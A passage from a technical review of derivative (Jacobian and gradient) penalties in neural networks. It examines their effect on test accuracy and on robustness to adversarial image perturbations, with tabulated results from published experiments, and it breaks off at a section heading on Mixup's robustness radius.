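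The third step does not always work. For f(x) = wx + b, the derivatives with respect to w and b are x and 1, and their squares sum to x² + 1. Reducing this sum cannot reduce the input derivative, w, because w does not appear in it. The bound still holds, with T = (x² + 1)/w², but it does not limit w. With two layers, f(x) = w₂w₁x, the weight derivatives are w₂x and w₁x. Their squares sum to x²(w₁² + w₂²), which is at least 2x²|w₁w₂|, so keeping the weight gradient small does limit the input derivative, w₁w₂. In general, according to Dherin and colleagues, the third step requires T to shrink more slowly than the squared weight gradient during training. The pressure on the input derivative also fades as the network fits the data, because the errors in step 2 go to zero.

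The learning rate and batch size affect much besides the Jacobian, so these experiments do not show that lower geometric complexity caused the higher accuracy. Lower is also not always better, since a network that gives every image the same output has a geometric complexity of zero. Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of 18 different widths and found a U-shaped curve when they plotted test loss against geometric complexity.

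Dherin and colleagues' results with wrong labels also seem to conflict with those of Novak and colleagues. Mislabelling up to a quarter of the training images lowered the geometric complexity, whereas random labels raised the Jacobian norm in Novak and colleagues' earlier study. The results probably differ because Dherin and colleagues measured each network when its test accuracy was highest, while Novak and colleagues waited until the network had memorised the labels.

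### Forcing the Jacobian down

Testing whether a smaller Jacobian improves accuracy requires reducing it directly. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Disciminative Models*, did this on small training sets, with 200 images per class for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 500 per class for Tiny-ImageNet. Their main penalty uses essentially the same random estimate of the squared Frobenius norm as Hoffman and colleagues. They compared it with Drucker and Le Cun's penalty on the loss-input gradient and with a confidence penalty, which rewards less certain predictions and contains no derivatives. The table gives test accuracy averaged over ten runs, each on a different random training set.

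| Dataset | No penalty | Logit Jacobian | Loss-input gradient | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.39% | 97.79% | 97.89% | 97.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.63% | 59.24% | 57.45% | 58.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.56% | 52.49% | 48.72% | 51.04% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 44.62% | 50.76% | – | – |

The Jacobian penalty improved accuracy on all four datasets, by 2.9 to 6.1 points on the harder three. The confidence penalty gave about three quarters of that gain on CIFAR-10 and half of it on CIFAR-100, so some of the benefit may come from limiting confidence rather than from smoothness. The two effects are not identical, though, since combining the confidence penalty with the loss-input gradient penalty on MNIST gave 98.07% accuracy, better than either alone.

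These experiments favoured regularisation in several ways. Varga and colleagues did not use data augmentation, another way to reduce overfitting. On Tiny-ImageNet, the accuracy of their penalised ResNet-18 was well below the 61.68% that an unpenalised one reached in *TransformMix*. They also tuned the strength of each penalty on 10,000 labelled validation images, five times as many as in the small MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. Someone with only 2,000 labelled images could not tune the penalty as well. The Tiny-ImageNet result may also be difficult to reproduce, because the appendix gives a coefficient of 20,000, far outside the stated search range of 0.0001 to 1.

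The benefit also depended on the other regularisers and on the amount of data. On the small MNIST set, the Jacobian penalty raised accuracy by 0.60 points in a network with only weight decay, 0.36 in one with dropout and 0.05 in one with batch normalisation. As the MNIST training set grew from 500 to 20,000 images, the best penalty coefficient fell from 0.03 to 0.001.

Hoffman and colleagues tested the penalty on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets and on very small ones. The table shows test accuracy after training on ten images per class and on the full set. It also shows the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian on test images after training on the full set.

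| Regulariser | MNIST, 10 per class | MNIST, full | Norm | CIFAR-10, 10 per class | CIFAR-10, full | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 98.9% | 32.9 | 20.5% | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 84.3% | 99.2% | 4.6 | 20.5% | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 83.9% | 98.6% | 21.5 | 24.4% | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 84.5% | 99.0% | 1.1 | 23.7% | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 86.3% | 99.1% | 1.2 | 26.1% | 78.6% | 5.2 |

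On the full MNIST set, where there were few errors left to remove, the Jacobian penalty made the Jacobian's norm thirty times smaller but raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, which is within the margin of error. With ten images per class, there was plenty of room for improvement, and the penalty raised accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 1.0 for ordinary weight decay.

Results on the full CIFAR-10 set fit less well with the idea that smaller derivatives mean better accuracy. The Jacobian penalty cut the norm by a factor of 29 and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while dropout raised the norm by 60% and produced the most accurate network. Hoffman and colleagues reused their MNIST coefficient for the penalty without tuning it, so a weaker penalty might have avoided the loss. The dropout result doesn't depend on that coefficient, and it shows that a network can generalise better with a larger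 Jacobian.

Part of the reduction in the norm may come from shrinking all the logits together, which doesn't change any predictions. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because on MNIST the penalty also moved the decision boundaries further from the images.

Hoffman and colleagues also tested the MNIST networks on USPS digits, which come from a different source. Accuracy was 80.4% without a regulariser, 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty, 83.3% with weight decay and 85.7% with all three regularisers. The gain from the Jacobian penalty alone was again within the margin of error.

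The largest gain on MNIST comes from a network with no other regulariser. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, trained a five-layer fully connected network on 1,000 images. Without a penalty, the mean squared Jacobian norm was 1,280 and test accuracy was 89.5%. A moderate penalty reduced the squared norm to 10.3 and raised accuracy to 93.3%. A penalty ten times stronger reduced the squared norm to 3.1, but raised accuracy only to 93.6%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from removing the very large derivatives of the unregularised network. Wu and Li do not report the variation between runs.

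DREG's gain of less than half a point over no regularisation fits this pattern. JacHess and MixupE don't isolate the effect of a first-derivative penalty, so their results can't confirm or contradict it.

### Between the training points

Varga and colleagues fitted a ReLU network to 100 noisy samples of sin(5x) to check whether penalised networks jump between the training points, where the penalty does not act. A stronger penalty made the fitted curve smoother everywhere, including between the samples. The network could represent a staircase that is flat at every sample, since it learned one when they added a second point with the same label right next to each original. However, gradient descent did not find that solution when only the penalty favoured it.

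An alternative is to penalise the integral of the Jacobian's squared norm over the whole input space, called the Dirichlet energy. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, show that this can fail in high dimensions. Suppose a function is zero except for a bump of height 1 and width w around each training point. The slopes on a bump are about 1/w, but they occupy a volume of only about wᵈ in d dimensions, so each bump adds roughly wᵈ⁻² to the energy. With w = 0.1 and d = 10, this is 0.00000001. The function can therefore fit the training data with almost no penalty, even though it is useless everywhere else.

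Their remedy is to integrate the squared Jacobian norm only over a small cube around each training point. The cube's half-width sets how far the penalty reaches, from the training points alone (the usual penalty) to the whole domain (the full Dirichlet energy). They can compute the integral exactly because their models are sums of products of piecewise polynomials in one variable. For a neural network, one could estimate it by evaluating the Jacobian penalty at a random point in each cube, which is close to what Rifai, Glorot and colleagues did with Gaussian noise.

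Karakasis and Sidiropoulos tested these models on six small tabular datasets, with 150 to 260 training examples each. The best version of their model used the local penalty on all six. They also trained neural networks with and without the ordinary Jacobian penalty, but did not try the local penalty on them. When they picked each network by its validation error, the best one used the Jacobian penalty on only two of the six datasets.

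On a dataset of radar signals labelled as good or bad, the penalty raised accuracy at all six network sizes, by 2.2 to 6.2 points, when the networks had been trained until they overfitted. When the networks were chosen by validation error, it changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +1.1 points, with no clear pattern across the sizes. Stopping training at the right time seems to have already prevented most of the harm from overfitting that the penalty could prevent. The test sets had only 91 examples, so the individual figures are rough.

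### When the penalty is too strong

A strong enough penalty forces the output towards a constant. Suppose a linear model f(x) = wx is fitted to the labels 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1, with mean squared error and a penalty μw². The loss (w − 1)² + μw² is lowest at w = 1/(1 + μ), so at μ = 1 both predictions are half their target values. This is a large error for regression, but it doesn't affect classification in this example because the signs are still right, which is one reason classifiers can tolerate a large reduction in the Jacobian.

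In the experiment with sin(5x), the best coefficient was 0.03, which cut the test error to a tenth of its unpenalised value. At 0.3 the error was 4.5 times the unpenalised value, and at 10 it was 120 times. Some of the heavily penalised networks learned a sawtooth function instead of the expected flat one, and the penalty itself was high. Gradient descent had got stuck in a poor solution, so increasing the coefficient does not guarantee a smaller Jacobian.

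Classifiers can also fail suddenly as the penalty grows. On the small MNIST set, accuracy rose with the coefficient of the loss-input gradient penalty, then collapsed at about 20. The threshold must depend on details of the training, because Varga and colleagues elsewhere list 50 as the best coefficient for a set of the same size.

### Can theory explain the gains?

Sokolić and colleagues bound the generalisation gap using the distance between the training examples and the decision boundary. If every training example is at least γ from the boundary, and the region containing the data is divided into cells smaller than γ, then a test input that shares a cell with a training example of its own class is on the right side of the boundary. Test inputs may still fall into cells that the training set did not cover properly, so the bound grows with the number of cells, roughly as √(N/n) for N cells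 and n training examples. A smaller Jacobian allows a larger γ and therefore fewer cells.

The bound's weakness is its dependence on the number of cells, which is roughly (1/γ)ᵏ if the data fill a k-dimensional region about 1 unit across. With k = 10, γ = 0.1 and 60,000 training examples, the square root in the bound is about 400, but the gap in accuracy cannot exceed 1. The bound is also far too sensitive to the Jacobian. If a thirtyfold smaller Jacobian made γ thirty times larger, the bound would shrink by a factor of 30⁵, or about 24 million. But in Hoffman and colleagues' experiment on the full MNIST set, accuracy changed by 0.1 points.

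Wu and Li use Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the losses of the permitted networks can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the training examples. The generalisation gap is at most twice this complexity, plus a term for unlucky samples. For networks whose mean squared Jacobian norm on the training set is at most r, they bound the complexity by

12 √(2rm) √(P/n) (√(log term) + √(π/2))

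where m is the mean squared length of the inputs and P is the number of weights. The proof assumes a ReLU network without biases, so that f(x) = J(x)x and a small Jacobian implies small outputs. It also assumes limits on the weights, the inputs and the loss. A further difficulty is that r comes from the training data, while the standard theorem requires a set of networks fixed in advance. Wu and Li suggest using the largest r over all possible training sets, but that could be much larger than the value they measured.

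The bound correctly predicts that reducing the Jacobian helps, but it is far too large to be realistic. The network has about 109,000 weights and was trained on 1,000 images, and the squared length of an MNIST image averages about 88. With r = 3.1, the bound on the gap is more than 7,000 even without the log term, while guessing at random among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3. The bound therefore can't explain the size of the measured accuracy gap, which fell from 10.5 to 5.8 points.

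For Mixup, Zhang, Deng and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity of generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. Their simplified penalty is proportional to θᵀΣθ, where θ contains the weights and Σ is the covariance of the data. Suppose θᵀΣθ is at most γ, which is now a limit on the penalty, not a distance. The score θᵀx is the dot product of Σ^½θ, whose length is at most √γ, and Σ^−½x, whose average squared length is the rank of Σ (the number of independent directions in which the data vary). The complexity is therefore at most about √(γ × rank/n). General bounds for linear classifiers have the input dimension d in place of the rank, which can be smaller. If one of two inputs is always zero, for example, d is 2 but the rank is 1.

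This bound can have a realistic size. For CIFAR-10, √(rank/n) is only 0.25 even if the rank is the full 3,072. But the rank is fragile, since adding tiny independent noise to every pixel raises it to d while hardly changing the data. The penalty also contains the average of p(1 − p), which approaches zero as a classifier becomes confident on well-separated data. The proof has to assume that this average stays large enough, which in such cases requires something else to already limit the weights. The simplified penalty also has an infinite coefficient at the values of α that people normally use. Even if these problems were solved, the bound would apply to linear models, while Mixup's users care about accuracy gains in deep networks.

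## What explicit penalties do to adversarial sensitivity

Test accuracy measures performance on randomly drawn inputs, whereas an attacker searches for the most damaging change to an input within a permitted size. A derivative penalty can therefore make a network much harder to attack even if its test accuracy hardly changes.

### The first-order bound

Suppose an attacker may change every input value by at most ε. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the loss by the sum of δᵢ ∂ℓ/∂xᵢ over all inputs. Each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as the derivative, so the largest possible increase is

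ε Σᵢ |∂ℓ/∂xᵢ| = ε‖∇ₓℓ‖₁

where the L1 norm, ‖·‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The perturbation that achieves this increase is ε sign(∇ₓℓ), which is the FGSM step.

In the two-input example at (1, 1), the loss-input gradient is (−0.475, 0.475) and its L1 norm is 0.95. For ε = 0.1, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.095. The actual rise is 0.099, from 0.644 to 0.743.

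To first order, then, minimising ℓ + ε‖∇ₓℓ‖₁ is the same as adversarial training, but it does not require constructing any perturbed inputs.

If the attacker's limit is instead on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the most damaging perturbation points along the gradient, and the loss rises by ε times the gradient's Euclidean length. Drucker and Le Cun's penalty is the square of this length. The choice of norm matters when there are many inputs. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 input values, and a gradient spread evenly over them has an L1 norm 388 times that of an equally long gradient concentrated on a single value. Drucker and Le Cun's penalty penalises both gradients equally, although the evenly spread one makes the network far more vulnerable to an attack that changes every pixel slightly.

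### What the gradient at x leaves out

The first-order formula uses only the slope at x, but the attacker moves a finite distance. Suppose that along some line the loss is ℓ(x) + gt + ½νt², where t is the distance, g the slope at x and ν the curvature. If the loss must rise by c before the network errs, the attacker has to move a distance of

t = (√(g² + 2νc) − g)/ν

For c = 1, the formula gives the following distances.

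| Slope at x | Distance without curvature | Distance with ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.68 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.71 |

Without curvature, a tenfold reduction in slope means the attacker must move ten times as far. With a curvature of 4, the same reduction increases the distance by only about a third, and even reducing the slope to zero gives little more protection.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues extend this formula to inputs with many dimensions, assuming that the loss is quadratic near x. With ν as the largest eigenvalue of the loss's input Hessian and g as the length of the gradient, the formula gives a lower bound on the Euclidean length of the shortest successful perturbation. Replacing g with the slope along the direction of greatest curvature gives an upper bound. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points in that direction.

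Their argument for a more linear loss is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that adversarial perturbations work because networks are too linear. That claim is about steepness, since many small weights add up to a large slope, and a linear loss protects the network only if it is also fairly flat.

Curvature also determines how much an attacker gains from taking several steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel to change by up to 4 levels out of 255. Its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM but 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After they fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples, which made its loss much less curved, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. Testing with a single-step attack therefore greatly overestimates robustness when the loss is curved, but gives a fair estimate when it is nearly linear.

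### Gradient masking

A network can be sensitive to small changes in x even when the slope and curvature of the loss at x are tiny. Take the single logit f(x) = 100x at x = 0.2, with true label 1. The logit is 20, so the network is almost certain and the slope of the loss is only about 0.0000002. Based on the slope, lowering x by 0.3 should raise the loss by about 0.00000006, but it actually changes the logit to −10 and raises the loss to 10. The quadratic formula, which also uses the curvature at x, puts the nearest error 259 units away, when the true distance is 0.2.

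In gradient masking, the gradient gives an attacker no useful direction, although adversarial perturbations exist nearby. A well-known case is defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier network. It divides the logits by a constant called the temperature during training but not at test time, so they are much larger at test time. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it with a temperature of 50. On MNIST and on notMNIST, a set of pictures of letters, the gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and FGSM usually returned the original image unchanged. The apparent robustness vanished when they used perturbations computed from another network. Similarly, a network that Hoffman and colleagues distilled at a temperature of 100 appeared to resist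 FGSM and PGD until they restored the division by 100 during the attack.

A penalty on the loss-input gradient could encourage masking, because a network can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. Ross and Doshi-Velez's measurements suggest this did not happen in their experiments. Their penalised networks assigned higher probabilities to the wrong classes than ordinary networks did, while distilled networks assigned those classes almost no probability.

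### The early record

Ross and Doshi-Velez applied Drucker and Le Cun's penalty to small convolutional networks on MNIST, notMNIST and SVHN. They computed FGSM perturbations for each network and tested them on all the others. The penalised networks resisted perturbations made for other networks better than undefended networks. They also generally did better than adversarially trained networks at perturbations larger than 0.3, the size used in adversarial training. But they seemed vulnerable to perturbations computed from their own gradients, as Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge. Resistance to perturbations made for other networks is weak evidence of robustness, since an attacker with access to the network can compute more effective ones.

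They also found that the perturbed images that fooled a penalised network often looked like the wrong class. In a pilot study, 11 participants chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the MNIST images made to fool the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary one. The attack, JSMA, changes a few influential pixels at a time until the network predicts the target. On SVHN, with a different attack, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The study was too small to be conclusive, but it shows why robustness is hard to measure at large perturbations, where the original label may no longer be right.

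Jakubovitz and Giryes used three attacks: FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly treats the decision boundaries as flat and moves the image towards the nearest one. The table gives the average length of the perturbation DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the length of the image.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.67% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 22.38% | 1.23% |
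| Loss-input gradient penalty | 23.43% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 29.03% | 2.08% |
| Logit Jacobian penalty | 34.24% | 3.42% |
| Logit Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 36.29% | 6.03% |

The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the adversarial distance DeepFool measured on CIFAR-10, and test accuracy rose slightly, from 88.79% to 89.16%. Rescaling the logits can't explain this result, because multiplying them all by a constant does not change the first-order distance that DeepFool relies on. However, DeepFool finds a successful perturbation, not necessarily the shortest, so the true distances may be smaller. The adversarial training in this comparison was also weak, barely better than no defence on CIFAR-10.

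Their measurements also show the limits of penalising derivatives only at the original images. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from 0.14 to 0.03 at the original images, but the penalised network's norm was 75% higher at the images perturbed by DeepFool than at the originals. With adversarial training, the two norms were almost equal, at 0.141 and 0.143.

Hoffman and colleagues used stronger attacks, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest successful perturbation. On MNIST, their Jacobian penalty alone protected the network better than adversarial training. But the adversarial training was also a weak baseline, because it used single-step perturbations of at most 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 (less than 3 levels out of 255), while the PGD attack could change pixels by up to 32 levels. The penalty also helped on CIFAR-10,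 although combining it with adversarial training gave mixed results under PGD. In general, they could double the distance to the nearest error without losing much accuracy on clean images. In a single run with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the penalty also improved robustness to both attacks, but not to random noise.

CURE, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed to penalise the curvature of the loss, is the first method here to come close to a serious adversarial-training baseline. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images and under 20-step PGD, which can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. The adversarial-training figures come from Mądry and colleagues.

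| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, CURE reached 28.4% accuracy under ten steps of PGD with a limit of 12 levels, compared with 33% for adversarial training and 0.9% for ordinary training. However, CURE lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 14 percentage points across the two datasets.

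Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the wide network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Under SPSA, an attack that does not use the network's gradients, its accuracy was 44.5%. These checks make severe masking unlikely, but they are less demanding than AutoAttack, which did not exist yet. Accuracy can be much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, even for a network trained on adversarial examples. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a wide ResNet trained with a single-step method was 51.31% accurate under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% accurate under AutoAttack, also with a limit of 8 levels. A similar drop would put CURE's ResNet-18 below 30%.

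*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the length of the longest row of the Jacobian. It reports better accuracy for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, both on clean images and under FGSM and PGD. The same caution applies to these results because neither attack is a substitute for AutoAttack.

### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

By 2024, the usual view was that gradient penalties were much less effective than adversarial training, especially on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, challenged it with a loss that follows the first-order bound closely:

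0.8 ℓ + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇ₓℓ‖₁

They set ε to 4/255, the size of the attack they wanted to resist. The constant σ = 0.225 accounts for the software dividing pixel values by about this amount before passing them to the network, which turns a change of ε in a pixel into a change of ε/σ in the network's input. The first-order approximation of adversarial training would weight the loss and the gradient term equally. Here the gradient term has 1.5 times the weight of the loss, as if the attacker could change each pixel by 6 levels instead of 4.

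They trained a Swin transformer, an image classifier that compares patches of an image within small windows, for 100 epochs on ImageNet. They started from a network that had already undergone ordinary training. The penalty used no adversarial images, but it and adversarial training shared a recipe that included Mixup and other augmentations. Adversarial training used three PGD steps to build each perturbation. The table shows accuracy on clean images, accuracy under AutoAttack at three perturbation limits, and the time to process one batch.

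| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, had slightly higher clean accuracy, and took 63% of the time per batch. Increasing the weight of the gradient term from 1.2 to 1.4, and reducing the weight of the loss to match, raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

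The comparison dates from September 2024, when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues described this adversarial-training recipe as the state of the art. A larger Swin transformer trained adversarially had already reached 59.56% by then. No other group seems to have repeated the experiment, and the table can't show how the penalty compares with the leading methods of 2026.

The evidence is against gradient masking, which is a concern here because the penalty shrinks the gradient that attackers use. AutoAttack includes the Square Attack, which does not need gradients. Doubling the number of iterations in the other attacks fooled the network on only 0.02% more images, and adding further attacks on only 0.08% more. Perturbations computed from the penalised network itself reduced its accuracy to 54%, while those computed from the adversarially trained network reduced it only to 63.59%. If the penalised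 network's gradients were misleading, we would expect the perturbations computed from them to be the less effective ones.

The penalty also lowered the curvature of the loss, although it applies only to the slope. The average spectral norm of the loss's input Hessian was about a million after ordinary training, 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. A reduction is expected because part of this Hessian is built from the network's first derivatives, which the penalty shrinks.

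The penalised and adversarially trained networks differ more away from the original images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from clean images towards ones perturbed by a five-step PGD attack. The two networks started with similar gradients and curvature, but gradients, curvature and loss all grew faster in the penalised network. The quadratic example predicts this weakness, which probably accounts for part of the remaining gap of 4.5 points. Applying the penalty at images with added Gaussian noise instead of the original ones raised robust accuracy by 0.4 points. Applying it at adversarial images raised robust accuracy to 56.49%, but required constructing those images.

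To first order, the loss at an FGSM perturbation equals the loss plus the L1 penalty, but FGSM training can collapse. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the Swin transformer with FGSM, its accuracy at epoch 57 was 52% under FGSM but 9.78% under 100 steps of PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, an FGSM-trained network with a clean accuracy of 84.89% had zero accuracy under AutoAttack. FGSM training evaluates the loss only at the end of a single step, so a network can reduce that loss by curving its loss surface without becoming robust to other perturbations. The gradient penalty did not collapse in this way.

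### Why the activation function matters

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier gradient penalties largely to ReLU. Swin transformers use GELU, a smooth activation. To isolate the effect of smoothness, they replaced the ReLU units in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, another smooth function. This reduced accuracy to zero, so they retrained each modified network for three epochs, and did the same with the ReLU version. They then trained every version for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training. The table gives ImageNet accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at 4/255.

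| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the gradient penalty but by only one point under adversarial training. With ReLU, the penalty also severely reduced clean accuracy, which means the network could not fit the data at this penalty strength.

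The likely reason is that the gradient does not capture how the penalty changes when a kink moves. Take f(x) = 5 ReLU(x − b) and a training input at x = 1. The squared slope there is 25 if b is below 1 and 0 if b is above 1. Its derivative with respect to b is zero in both cases, so gradient descent has no information that raising b past 1 would remove the penalty. With a smooth activation, the slope changes gradually with b, and the sign of the derivative shows which direction lowers the penalty. Etmann expected averaging over batches to make such jumps harmless, but this experiment contradicts that, at least for a strong penalty. Pal and colleagues chose GELU for a related reason, since with ReLU the curvature term in their expansion would have been zero almost everywhere.

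Penalties can still help ReLU networks. Jakubovitz and Giryes improved one on MNIST, though with a milder penalty and weaker attacks. CURE worked on a ResNet-18, whose standard version uses ReLU, but CURE's finite step can detect nearby kinks. The optimiser may also have limited earlier results. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training with a strong penalty failed, even in smooth networks, without a very small initial learning rate and an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, such as Adam. Hoffman and colleagues had used plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

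Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested how smooth the activation should be. They varied the largest second derivative of three families of activations, including Softplus and Swish (SiLU with adjustable sharpness), from below 1 to as much as 50. They used three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy was consistently highest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The following figures are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

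| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Swish, standard | 0.50 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Swish, sharpened | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| Softplus, sharpened | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |

Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so small differences may be due to chance. The broad pattern is more convincing, because the curves for the three families nearly coincide below a second derivative of 15. Yu and colleagues explain this pattern by the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which was lowest in the same range. However, they measured that curvature in ordinarily trained networks, and it is different from the input curvature that CURE penalises.

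The results show that smoothness alone is not enough under adversarial training. Standard Swish did 3.3 points worse than ReLU here, but 1.8 points better in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The range of 4 to 10 for the largest second derivative may not suit gradient penalties, as nobody appears to have tested it with one. The penalty failed with ReLU, and a Softplus unit with a value of 7 is already close to ReLU. The GELU and SiLU units that worked well with the penalty have values below 1.

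On CIFAR-10, using a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained 39.60% under AutoAttack at 8/255 with the gradient penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. The gap is small, but the adversarially trained baseline was probably poor, since its clean accuracy was only 69.81%. The ReLU network in Yu and colleagues' 2026 comparison had a robust accuracy almost 12 points above the penalty's.

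### Gradients that follow image edges

Robust and ordinary networks differ in where their gradients are large, as well as in how large they are. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared each pixel's influence on the correct class's logit with how sharply the brightness changes at that pixel. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was −0.45 for the ordinary Swin transformer and +0.56 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained one. The ordinary network therefore tended to be more sensitive in flat areas of the image, and the robust networks along edges.

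To test whether this pattern contributes to robustness or just accompanies it, they trained a network to produce it. For each image, they picked a class at random, favouring those to which the network gave higher probability, and computed the gradient of its logit. The loss rewarded a small angle between this gradient and a map of the image's edges, but did not penalise the gradient's length. The network reached a clean accuracy of 76.80% and a robust accuracy of 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255. This robust accuracy was 62% of what adversarial training achieved. Training could still have shortened the gradient indirectly, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the gradient's direction from that of its length.

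Two variants failed. Aligning the gradient of the loss with the edges made no progress in 27 epochs. Aligning only the absolute values of the logit's gradient produced the edge pattern, but the gradient's sign flipped from pixel to pixel and the network was not robust. The edge map has no negative entries, so in the successful version the gradient had to keep the same sign along an edge. Some of the benefit may therefore come from gradients that vary smoothly across the image rather than from the edges themselves.

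## Adversarial sensitivity after Mixup training

Mixup adds almost no computation to training and usually improves clean accuracy, so it would be an attractive defence if it also made networks robust. Zhang, Deng and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect some robustness. They compare the Mixup loss with the adversarial loss, which is the loss after an attacker has perturbed every training input. Under certain conditions, their second-order approximation of the Mixup loss is at least as large as a second-order approximation of the adversarial loss, so if the approximate Mixup loss is low, the approximate adversarial loss must be low too.

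### A bound on the adversarial loss

Suppose the attacker may move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to r. For a single logit f without second derivatives, the most damaging direction is along ∇f or directly against it. To second order, the logistic loss then becomes

ℓ + r |p − y| ‖∇f‖ + ½r² p(1 − p) ‖∇f‖²

The two added terms resemble R₁ and R₂, the first-derivative terms in the Mixup loss. If the training inputs have mean zero and f(x) = ∇f·x, as in a ReLU network without biases, we can compare them in three steps:

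1. R₁ is E[a] times the average of (y − p)f(x). For a correctly classified example, y − p and f(x) have the same sign, so their product is |y − p| |f(x)|.
2. Since f(x) = ∇f·x, its size is ‖∇f‖ ‖x‖ |cos|, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the input and the gradient there. R₁ therefore equals the attacker's first-order term at r = E[a] ‖x‖ |cos|.
3. R₂ contains ∇fᵀS∇f, where S is the data covariance plus xxᵀ. Dropping the covariance leaves f(x)². The average of a² is also at least the square of the average of a, so R₂ is at least the attacker's second-order term at the same r.

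The result is Theorem 3.1 for logistic regression and Theorem 3.3 for ReLU networks. Both theorems also give a single radius for all examples, based on the shortest input and the smallest |cos|. In the two-point example with f(x) = 2x and α = 1, the cosine is 1 and r is 1/3. The second-order adversarial loss is 0.230, below the second-order Mixup loss of 0.276.

The proof for ReLU networks depends on these conditions:

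- There are two classes, and the loss is logistic.
- The network classifies every training example correctly. With f(x) = −2x, which misclassifies both points, the second-order Mixup loss is 1.610. This is less than the loss of 2.127 without any attack, so it can't be an upper bound on the adversarial loss.
- At every training input, f(x) = ∇f·x and the second derivatives are zero. Bias terms generally break the first of these.
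- The training inputs have mean zero. The proofs use this condition, although the theorems do not state it.
- Every training input has at least some minimum length, which sets the scale of the single radius.

### The size of the radius

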